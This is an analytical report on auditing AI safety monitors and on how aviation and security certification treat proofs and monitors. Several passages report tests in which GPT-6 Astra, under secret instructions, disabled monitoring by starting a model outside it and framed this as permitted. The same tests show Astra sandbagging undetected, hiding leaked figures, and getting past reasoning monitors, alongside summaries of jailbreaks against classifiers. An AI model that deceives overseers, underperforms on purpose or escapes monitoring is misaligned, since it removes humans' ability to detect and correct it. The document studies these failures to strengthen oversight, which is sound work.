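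A misuse classifier checks users' requests and the model's answers for forbidden content. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, calls its versions "constitutional classifiers" because they are trained on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The original design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) has one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The second runs while the model is writing, so it can stop an answer partway.

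Many current language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a second language model, reads these steps. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that misbehaving models often state their intentions there, for example with the words "Let's hack". They give two reasons why monitoring works. First, in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has written, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to appear in the text. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even when they don't need to, though this tendency could disappear.

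An activation probe reads the numbers that a model computes internally, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A probe computes a score from the model's activations and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Probes take little compute because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a medium-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

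Probes can fail on inputs unlike their training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. Averaging the score over a long document dilutes the effect of a short harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring tokens instead did better.

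### Handing over to a trusted controller

An alarm can also trigger a switch from the AI system to a simpler controller that engineers have proved correct or thoroughly tested. The AI system can remain unverified, as long as the switch happens early enough for the simpler controller to recover. Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

The drone from the discussion of barrier certificates, with trees 3 metres from its path, shows what "early enough" means. Suppose the wind can push the drone sideways at 1 metre per second and an AI pilot can add half a metre per second, so that the drone drifts by up to 1.5 metres in a second. The monitor has to hand over to the proved controller once the drone is 1.5 metres off its path. If the drone is just inside that line, one more second under the AI pilot leaves it just short of the trees at worst, and the proved controller then brings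 it back. If the alarm takes effect one second late, the drone can drift 3 metres over the two seconds before the handover, so no switching point is safe, not even the centre of the path.

A language model agent, which takes actions on a computer, rarely has a trusted substitute that could finish its task. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the agent's output, replacing it with a safer action or reviewing it in more depth. A chatbot can nearly always refuse safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the data in a worse state than if it had continued. The auditor should therefore ask what state an interruption would leave the system in.

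### Ten harmful actions in a million

A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that do. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both. Suppose 10 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and a monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

real alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

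Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, checking them all takes more than 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. A company with time to check 100 randomly chosen alarms would have about a one in ten chance of finding any harmful action. Reviewers who have just dismissed several hundred false alarms will probably examine the next one less carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

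OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one of the company's monitors, which grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 means that an action belongs to a broader misaligned plan. Outside artificial tests, every level-4 alarm so far has been false.

A second monitor that checks only the alarms of the first can reduce the load. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, about 100 false alarms remain and the pair still catches 9.8 of the 10 harmful actions. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a system silently alongside Anthropic's live traffic for a month. A probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and together they flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the classifier would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. Because the system refuses automatically, a false alarm denies a user an answer but takes no reviewer's time.

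A monitor that never raises an alarm classifies 999,990 of the million actions correctly, so it would meet a standard that requires 99.9% accuracy, while the monitor in the example would fail. If the standard requires only a minimum detection rate, a monitor can meet it by raising an alarm at every action. A usable requirement has to set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum false alarm rate, state how many alarms the reviewers can handle, and specify the traffic used to measure the rates, because the rates depend on it. Cunningham and colleagues set two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, but on Anthropic's traffic the same systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Their probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so a laboratory might see many more false alarms than the average customer.

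Detection is harder to measure because harmful cases are rare. By the zero-failure calculation, a monitor must catch all of 299 harmful cases to support a detection rate of 99% with 95% confidence. If ten actions per million are harmful, about 30 million actions would contain that many cases, and someone would have to find them without relying on the monitor. Testers therefore stage harmful cases, and the auditor has to ask how closely these resemble real ones.

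### What share of the traffic does it cover?

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model at the time. According to OpenAI, a monitor reads Astra's reasoning, actions and conversations when the model uses tools, for example to run code. Coverage depends on which interface customers use. One interface has no monitoring of this kind because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. On another, the monitor examines some requests individually and can send alerts, but it can't connect them to one another or pause the conversation.

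A monitor that checks each request in isolation can miss a harmful project if an attacker divides it into steps that each look permissible and spreads them over several sessions or accounts. OpenAI includes this risk in its threat model. The auditor should therefore ask what share of requests the monitor receives, and for what share it receives the whole sequence of related requests.

The total should include training and testing, when a model can already do damage. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on both after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now monitors all of Astra's tool use during training and testing as well.

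A monitor's test results are also limited to the topics tested. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues' main experiments covered only cyberattacks, and only in users' inputs. Neither set of results is evidence of how well a monitor would detect fraud, for example.

A customer that wants to run its own monitor may also not receive enough of the model's reasoning to do so. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used the ordinary customer interface, it received summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

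### How fast is the alarm, and what follows it?

OpenAI's monitor for misaligned actions runs alongside the agent without pausing each action, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. If an agent deletes a backup in one second and the alarm comes a minute later, the alarm helps only with the investigation. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI also has a probe that pauses text on its way to the user while another check tests whether it is harmful. This prevents more harm but makes users wait. An auditor should compare the slowest alarms with the time the system needs to do something irreversible, because the average delay can hide alarms that come too late.

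After a serious alarm, OpenAI's system can pause or end the conversation. In some products, the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. Letting the user decide is reasonable when an agent has exceeded the user's instructions, but useless when the user wanted the harmful result. OpenAI has separate misuse monitors for that case.

Inside OpenAI, the monitor assigns each problem a priority, and only the highest brings in the security team immediately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage in tests, Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest priority. A developer might still count such a case as detected, so the auditor has to ask whether "detected" means that someone responded or only that the problem was logged. OpenAI has also promised some customers not to retain their data, so it sometimes lacks a detailed record and can't always explain afterwards why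 it stopped a conversation.

### Who can switch it off?

The auditor needs a list of the people and accounts that can disable the monitor, change its threshold or exempt a customer, and a log of every time they did so. A developer can also send the system an hourly test case that is harmless but should always raise an alarm. If no alarm comes, the monitor has stopped working.

The monitored system belongs on the list if it has the necessary access. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked on an ordinary programming task in a replica of the company's infrastructure while following secret instructions to commit sabotage, such as disabling monitoring. In one run, it started a model outside the monitoring system and presented this as part of permitted testing. A specialised monitor that could read its reasoning and actions raised no alarm. Astra had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage, and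 such successes were rare, but the example is a good reason to keep a monitor's controls out of the monitored system's reach.

### Are its errors independent of the system's?

Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a monitor catches 99% of the same requests. If their errors are independent, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If they fail on the same requests, 1 in 100 does. A developer who multiplies the two failure rates is assuming their errors are independent, and the auditor should ask for evidence of that.

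Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain harmful information. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier correlated less than the scores of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with the classifier let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weight of each monitor using the test data, which inflates the result, although equal weights worked almost as well. Kramár and colleagues had their probe pass uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, but the error bars are wide. Lower correlation is useful, but the monitors were not independent in either experiment.

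A chain-of-thought monitor relies on evidence written by the system it monitors. In its main tests of Astra's readability, OpenAI also used Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor. Two models from the same company may share blind spots, so an auditor could reasonably ask for a comparison with another company's model.

### How was it tested against deliberate evasion?

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers and published the results. The testers look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they found one in a public test of the first-generation classifiers, which used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

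Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs for the successor. They counted an attack as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | High-risk attacks | Attempts | Attacks per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
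| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the last design were no better than the first, testers would have had roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but testers learn from their failures. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, which is good evidence that breaking it takes considerable effort but doesn't establish a failure rate.

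An auditor should also ask how skilled the best attackers were, what tools and time they had, and whether they could see how the monitor responded. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got past the third design and drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model gives. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with much effort and automated tools.

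Probes have had mixed results. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports better results for a different task, detecting that an agent has read hostile instructions hidden in a document. Its probes reached AUROCs between 0.956 and 1.000 under two kinds of attack on two open models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The monitor with 10,000 false alarms would have an AUROC of 0.99, so an auditor also needs the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

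### What OpenAI found about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI measures monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did and why. A model performs a task, and another model then answers a question about it, with three kinds of test:

- Testers add something to the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer.
- The task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
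- Testers can check a fact about the result, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor has to infer it.

The score, called g-mean², is the detection rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor passes. It is useful for comparing models, but it is a poor guide to reviewers' workload. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.98.

When the monitor could read only the reasoning, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less and sometimes writes nothing. A monitor that could read everything also did worse with Astra, while one that saw only actions did better. Part of that improvement is not reassuring, because in one test both models secretly passed on confidential figures and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

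Astra can also control what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an added rule for the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. AISI found a similar increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. AISI also estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra solves half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take a person under 4 minutes. AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be too high if it saw some of the problems in training.

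OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use these abilities to evade monitors. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. Just telling Astra about this monitor made it write less and lowered the detection rate, but a monitor that also checked the actions still caught every attack.

The results were much worse for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. On questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when instructed to. When they were also instructed to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also sees the actions, caught almost none from either model. Seeing the actions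 helps little here because a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as an honest mistake.

Astra never evaded a monitor with full access when OpenAI asked it to solve difficult maths problems secretly during other work. OpenAI chose problems that Astra cannot solve without written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk mainly concerns misbehaviour that needs little reasoning.

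OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. This evidence for better behaviour is weaker than it looks, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If both models had misbehaved equally often and the monitor had missed twice as much of Astra's misbehaviour, the counts could have been much the same as these.

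Tests that check actions directly avoid this problem. On very difficult hacking exercises, Sol attacked a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. That is stronger evidence of improvement, but in a different simulation AISI saw Astra take malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs.

### Does anyone measure it again after each update?

A monitor can get worse when the model it watches changes, even if nobody has changed the monitor. OpenAI's findings show how much can change from one model to the next. Probes are especially sensitive to these changes because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI trains and adjusts its probes separately for each model. An auditor should reject results for an earlier model unless the developer has repeated at least the main tests on the current one.

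Some tests can be repeated often because they use few resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to reach the answer). A sudden drop in either would be a useful warning. But a high score doesn't establish that a monitor would catch a model that is trying to hide something, so these measures can't replace tests of evasion.

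Even the full tests could mislead. In one test, the monitor's detection rate fell when OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable, though Astra could not raise the rate on request. A model that recognised tests could therefore reason openly in them and conceal more in real use, but nobody has shown that Astra does this. The auditor can ask how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and whether the monitor's detection rate differs in those cases.

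### Should developers have to keep reasoning readable?

Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from AI companies, universities and institutes, recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They do not ask for a binding rule. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, has since urged a co-author, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard because OpenAI had reportedly used looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer runs text through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. The experts in Fortune's article worry less about Astra than about competitors copying and extending the technique until nobody can read a model's reasoning.

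The best argument for a common rule on readable reasoning is competitive pressure. A company that gives up readable reasoning for better performance pushes its competitors to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to keep it. Readable reasoning would also be hard to replace, because in cases such as sandbagging it may be the only available evidence of intent.

Korbak and colleagues also give reasons for caution. Some ways of training a model's reasoning directly might make its behaviour much safer while making it only slightly harder to monitor, and a fixed rule could prevent developers from using them. A rule could also encourage developers to train a model until its reasoning satisfies a grader, and the model may then learn to leave out the incriminating sentence and act as before. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, because companies that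 fear embarrassment could train it to look safe.

Astra's case weakens the argument for rules about training methods and architecture. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control. If OpenAI is right, banning such pressure and such changes would not have prevented the increase. Outsiders have not confirmed OpenAI's account, and the company is still investigating the cause.

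A requirement for measured results has better support. Testers can stage misbehaviour and count how often a monitor finds it. It is harder to pass this test with harmless-looking text than to get a good readability score with it. Developers would have to keep the test cases out of training, but they might still train for monitorability by other means. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests three training methods for this purpose on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

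A rule that prescribes chain-of-thought monitoring could also become outdated quickly. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the method will very likely no longer serve its present function in a year. OpenAI is less definite, but says similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative. A rule that instead required a detection rate could stay in force if developers changed methods. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says a safety case resting on readable reasoning also needs evidence of what the model can do without such reasoning.

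## How do aviation and computer security accept proofs and monitors as evidence?

Before a developer writes any software, aviation authorities decide how much evidence they want. Engineers work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. The severity of the worst outcome determines how rare that failure must be and how strictly the developer must work on any software involved. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the American and European authorities accept, has five levels of strictness, each with a number of objectives the developer must meet.

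| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Each condition's own effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | No set share of the code |
| None | None | E | 0 | Nothing |

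Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, one test that triggers the warning is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that height and wheel position can each change the outcome on their own, which takes three tests: low with wheels up, low with wheels down, and high with wheels up. For 30 of the 71 objectives at level A, someone independent of the author must do the checking.

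The limit of 10⁻⁹ comes from accident records. Regulators estimated that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, leaving 10⁻⁹ for each.

Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets this limit from the failure rates of its parts. Software has no such parts, and testing cannot confirm a rate this low, so DO-178C attaches no failure rate to level A. Approval means that the developer met 71 objectives. Levy and Perl cite aviation as proof that regulators can set and verify quantitative limits for highly complex systems, but for software, the authorities set the limit and then accept a demanding process instead of a measured failure rate.

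Levy and Perl also report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, though that depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what its requirements specified. Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly counteract it. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake.

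### When a proof replaces a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests with formal proofs. Airbus had already done this for parts of the A380's software before the supplement appeared in 2011. The developer has to supply several things besides the proof:

- a notation with a precise mathematical meaning, and a justification that the proof method is sound
- a list of the proof's assumptions, with a reason to accept each one
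- evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no code they don't call for
- evidence that the compiled program keeps the proved property, if the proof concerns the source code
- some tests on the real computer

The demand for completeness is the hardest to meet with a neural network. Test coverage normally helps engineers find code that does not trace to any requirement, so a developer who drops the tests needs another way to find such code. The ACAS Xu proofs of 2017 established ten properties of collision-avoidance networks, but these properties do not determine the correct advice in many encounters.

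DO-330 covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is reliable enough for its task. A developer has to qualify a tool if it replaces a step in the process and nobody checks its output. A tool that generates level A code needs almost as much evidence as the code itself, while a tool that only looks for errors needs much less. The user of an error-finding tool mainly has to state what it must do and test that it does so, but needs more evidence if they rely on its result to skip other work.

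The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may need no qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. Otherwise, people who rely on the output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By this reasoning, a neural-network verifier needs no qualification if a qualified proof checker confirms every proof, and an AI system could write flight software if others fully verified the code. Without a proof checker, ordinary qualification tests might not be enough, since Zhou and colleagues found bugs in leading verifiers only by using deliberately planted counterexamples.

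### Why neural networks do not fit

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes traceability as the core of the traditional certification process. Developers link each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software satisfies it. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider some aspects of machine learning fundamentally incompatible with this approach.

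If a network is required to recognise runways, engineers can't break that requirement down into smaller ones that each correspond to a few lines of code. The training images determine what the network treats as a runway, at what distance and in what weather. If they include no snow-covered runways, a requirement is effectively missing, but no document shows this.

Code coverage also fails to measure how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The program that runs a ReLU network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, plus one decision about whether a number is positive. A single input usually makes some neurons active and others inactive, so one test can execute every statement and produce both outcomes of that decision. Coverage would probably be just as complete if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers.

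*WG-114*, a working group's page at the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, attributes the difficulty to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is misleading for a network with fixed weights, which gives the same answer to the same input apart from rounding effects. The larger problem is that nobody can trace the answer to a requirement.

Compilers also make neural networks harder to trace. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) explains that TVM, a common compiler for neural networks, transforms a network so many times that engineers struggle to follow it into the final program. The team, from Airbus and the French research centre ONERA, wrote a simpler compiler that saves its result after each stage so that engineers can inspect it. They used it to run a small image classifier on a simulated chip. This approach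 could make the compiled program traceable, but not the weights.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown that selected neural network applications, such as reading runway signs, are compatible with the conventional process up to level C. At higher levels, the conventional methods are not enough.

### EASA's guidance and the missing standard

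EASA's guidance adds steps for machine learning to the usual sequence of requirements, design, code and tests. The developer has to show that the training data represent the operating domain, then verify the model after training and again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The guidance also calls for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which limit how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that the theoretical bounds for large networks are often too loose to be useful, but applicants with such networks still have to meet this objective.

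None of this is a finished rule yet, and the industry standard that would support it is late.

| Document | Scope | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | AI that assists people or cooperates with them | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Released for comment on 3 June 2026 |
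| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed on 10 November 2025 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

EASA describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper under its current roadmap, and the consultation on it lasted ten weeks. Comments on the 2025 proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving toward requirements for separate areas of aviation.

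ED-324 and ARP6983 are two numbers for the same standard, which EUROCAE is writing with SAE International, a US-based engineering organisation. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and in 2021 published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an analysis of why developers cannot rely on existing standards for machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August of that year, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. When that month arrived, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

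Even the finished text will cover only part of the field. *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* (Pai, 2023) explains that the first issue covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before use. EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Developers of leading language models already use reinforcement learning extensively.

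### Safety Nets

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid the problem of generalisation by checking every input. Their example is ACAS X, a new family of collision-avoidance systems. ACAS X looks up each encounter in a table that scores the possible advice, and gives the pilot the advice with the highest score. A heavily reduced table for unmanned aircraft still needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer may have 512 MB. A neural network can compress the table, but the network gives the wrong advice in some encounters.

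A Safety Net is a compressed network plus a list of its mistakes. Christensen and colleagues built two, using simplified open-source versions of ACAS X:

1. They trained small networks on every entry in the table.
2. They ran the networks on every entry again and compared the advice with the table.
3. They stored each entry on which the network was wrong, with the correct advice, in a list of exceptions.
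4. In use, the program rounds the measured situation to the nearest entry and looks for it in the list. If it isn't there, the program uses the network's advice.

| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
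| Size of the exception lists | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advice as the table for every entry. Because the test checks every entry, it needs neither a verifier nor a confidence level. A poor network only makes the list longer. Christensen and colleagues argue that the method meets EASA's objectives on generalisation bounds and on verification against requirements. This is their own assessment, not EASA's, but the argument is sound for the entries they checked.

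Real encounters usually fall between the entries. In the turning system, an aircraft 44,000 feet away is treated as being 40,000 or 48,000 feet away. The entries for its direction are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift it by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,500 feet to the side at that distance. The original system combines the scores of neighbouring entries, so its advice can differ from the Safety Net's. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee for the space between entries to future work. An earlier version from 2021 did cover the space between entries, but only for one value of the time to the closest approach and one speed for each aircraft. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to check the network throughout each box, and added the boxes they could not verify to the exceptions.

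The guarantee also depends on the table and the hardware. If the table contains bad advice, the Safety Net reproduces it. If the flight computer rounds numbers differently from the computer that ran the check, the difference could reverse the order of two nearly equal scores, so the developer would have to repeat the check on the flight computer.

The simplified turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion entries per network, compared with 53,792 in their version. At the speed they measured, a workstation could still check one network in about seven hours. Memory is the greater obstacle because, if the error rate and the number of networks stayed the same, the exceptions would take up more than 2 GB even in their proposed compact format, over four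 times the flight computer's memory.

The method cannot be used when nobody can list the inputs or supply the right answers. There are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Even if a computer could go through them all, developers have no table of correct answers to compare the outputs with, which is why they train image and language models.

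### Bounding a function that nobody can verify

The standards organisation ASTM International first published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance, in 2017. Runtime assurance is the handover to a trusted controller. The developer verifies the monitor, the switch and the backup function to the level that the hazard requires, and can then offer less evidence for the complex function.

Adding a monitor and backup is attractive because the AI itself then only has to meet a failure rate that is practical to test. Suppose an AI pilot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to handle one such mistake in a million. If the failures are independent, a dangerous outcome occurs once in a billion hours. About 3,000 hours without a mistake would support the first figure with 95% confidence. Testing the second would take about three million staged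 mistakes, so authorities would have to accept it based on how the monitor and backup, which are much simpler software, were developed.

The US Air Force already uses this arrangement, with the pilot as the unverified function. A system on its F-16 fighters takes control when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and it has saved at least ten pilots. It works because engineers can define the danger from a map of the terrain and the aircraft's motion, and because pulling up is nearly always the right response.

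The boundary is harder to define if the monitor has to detect that the aircraft has left the operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that some relations between conditions, such as those that depend on weather, are almost impossible to specify beforehand. They derive the domain from recorded conditions instead. Each record i gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as

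α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

Two records that each give 0.5 produce a combined score of 0.75. A condition belongs to the domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the developers set using records they held back. An out-of-distribution detector could use this score.

An ASTM standard usually remains one option among several even after a regulator accepts it. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a different ASTM standard, F3264-25, as a way to comply with 65 sections of its rules for small aircraft. Manufacturers may propose other ways to comply, but the FAA must approve them. The technical details can therefore change without a new law, and the regulator keeps the final decision.

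### Common Criteria and the version problem

Common Criteria is the main international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The vendor writes a security target, which specifies what the product protects, against which threats and under which assumptions. An approved laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national certification body issues the certificate. Seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is.

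The top two levels require a formal model of the security policy, and EAL7 also requires a formal specification of the product's functions. Few products get that far. Fox-IT's data diode has an EAL7 certificate, but its security function is very simple: it lets data pass in one direction only.

Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002. It covered the system with Service Pack 3 and one named fix, in a documented configuration. The requirements were written for well-managed users without hostile intentions who needed protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security. A company that connected such a computer to the internet faced threats the evaluation hadn't considered. Microsoft also kept publishing patches for newly found vulnerabilities, so customers had to choose between the certified version and the safer one. Vendors can now extend a certificate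 to a version with minor changes by documenting the effects of those changes, but major changes require a new evaluation.

Vendors have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive. In the 1990s some reported spending between $1 million and $2.5 million on evaluations comparable to EAL4. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office warned that a shortage of government validators could cause further delays. It also found that the American programme had no performance measures to demonstrate its usefulness, which is the more serious criticism because it leaves open whether the spending improved security. The American scheme later replaced general levels with protection profiles, which set requirements and tests for a single type of product, such as a firewall. This makes evaluations faster and easier to compare, but gives evaluators less freedom to examine what is unusual about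 a product.

### What general-purpose models could take over

The rule on tools applies to AI almost unchanged, because it depends on who checks the output rather than on how the tool works. A regulator could also tie approval to one version and configuration of a model, as Common Criteria does. Runtime assurance works wherever engineers can define a forbidden action exactly and stop it safely. For example, verified software could prevent an agent from making a payment above a fixed limit, but not from giving harmful advice.

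Aviation's way of assigning levels is useful but harder to apply to language models. Each level applies to a function in an aircraft, so the same program may need level A for one function and level D for another. Likewise, a language model that drafts letters would need less evidence than the same model controlling a pump. But a user can ask the letter-writing model for help with a weapon. A regulator who takes such misuse into account would have to apply the strictest level to the model itself.

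That level assumes a list of possible failures. Engineers can draw one up for a device that gives one of five pieces of advice, but nobody can for a model that answers questions on any subject, and Boeing, despite its experience, misjudged even a narrow case. That level also assumes a stable design. A long approval process is worthwhile for an airliner, which may fly for decades with software that changes slowly. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so an evaluation as slow as those that Common Criteria vendors complained about could end after most customers had stopped using the model.

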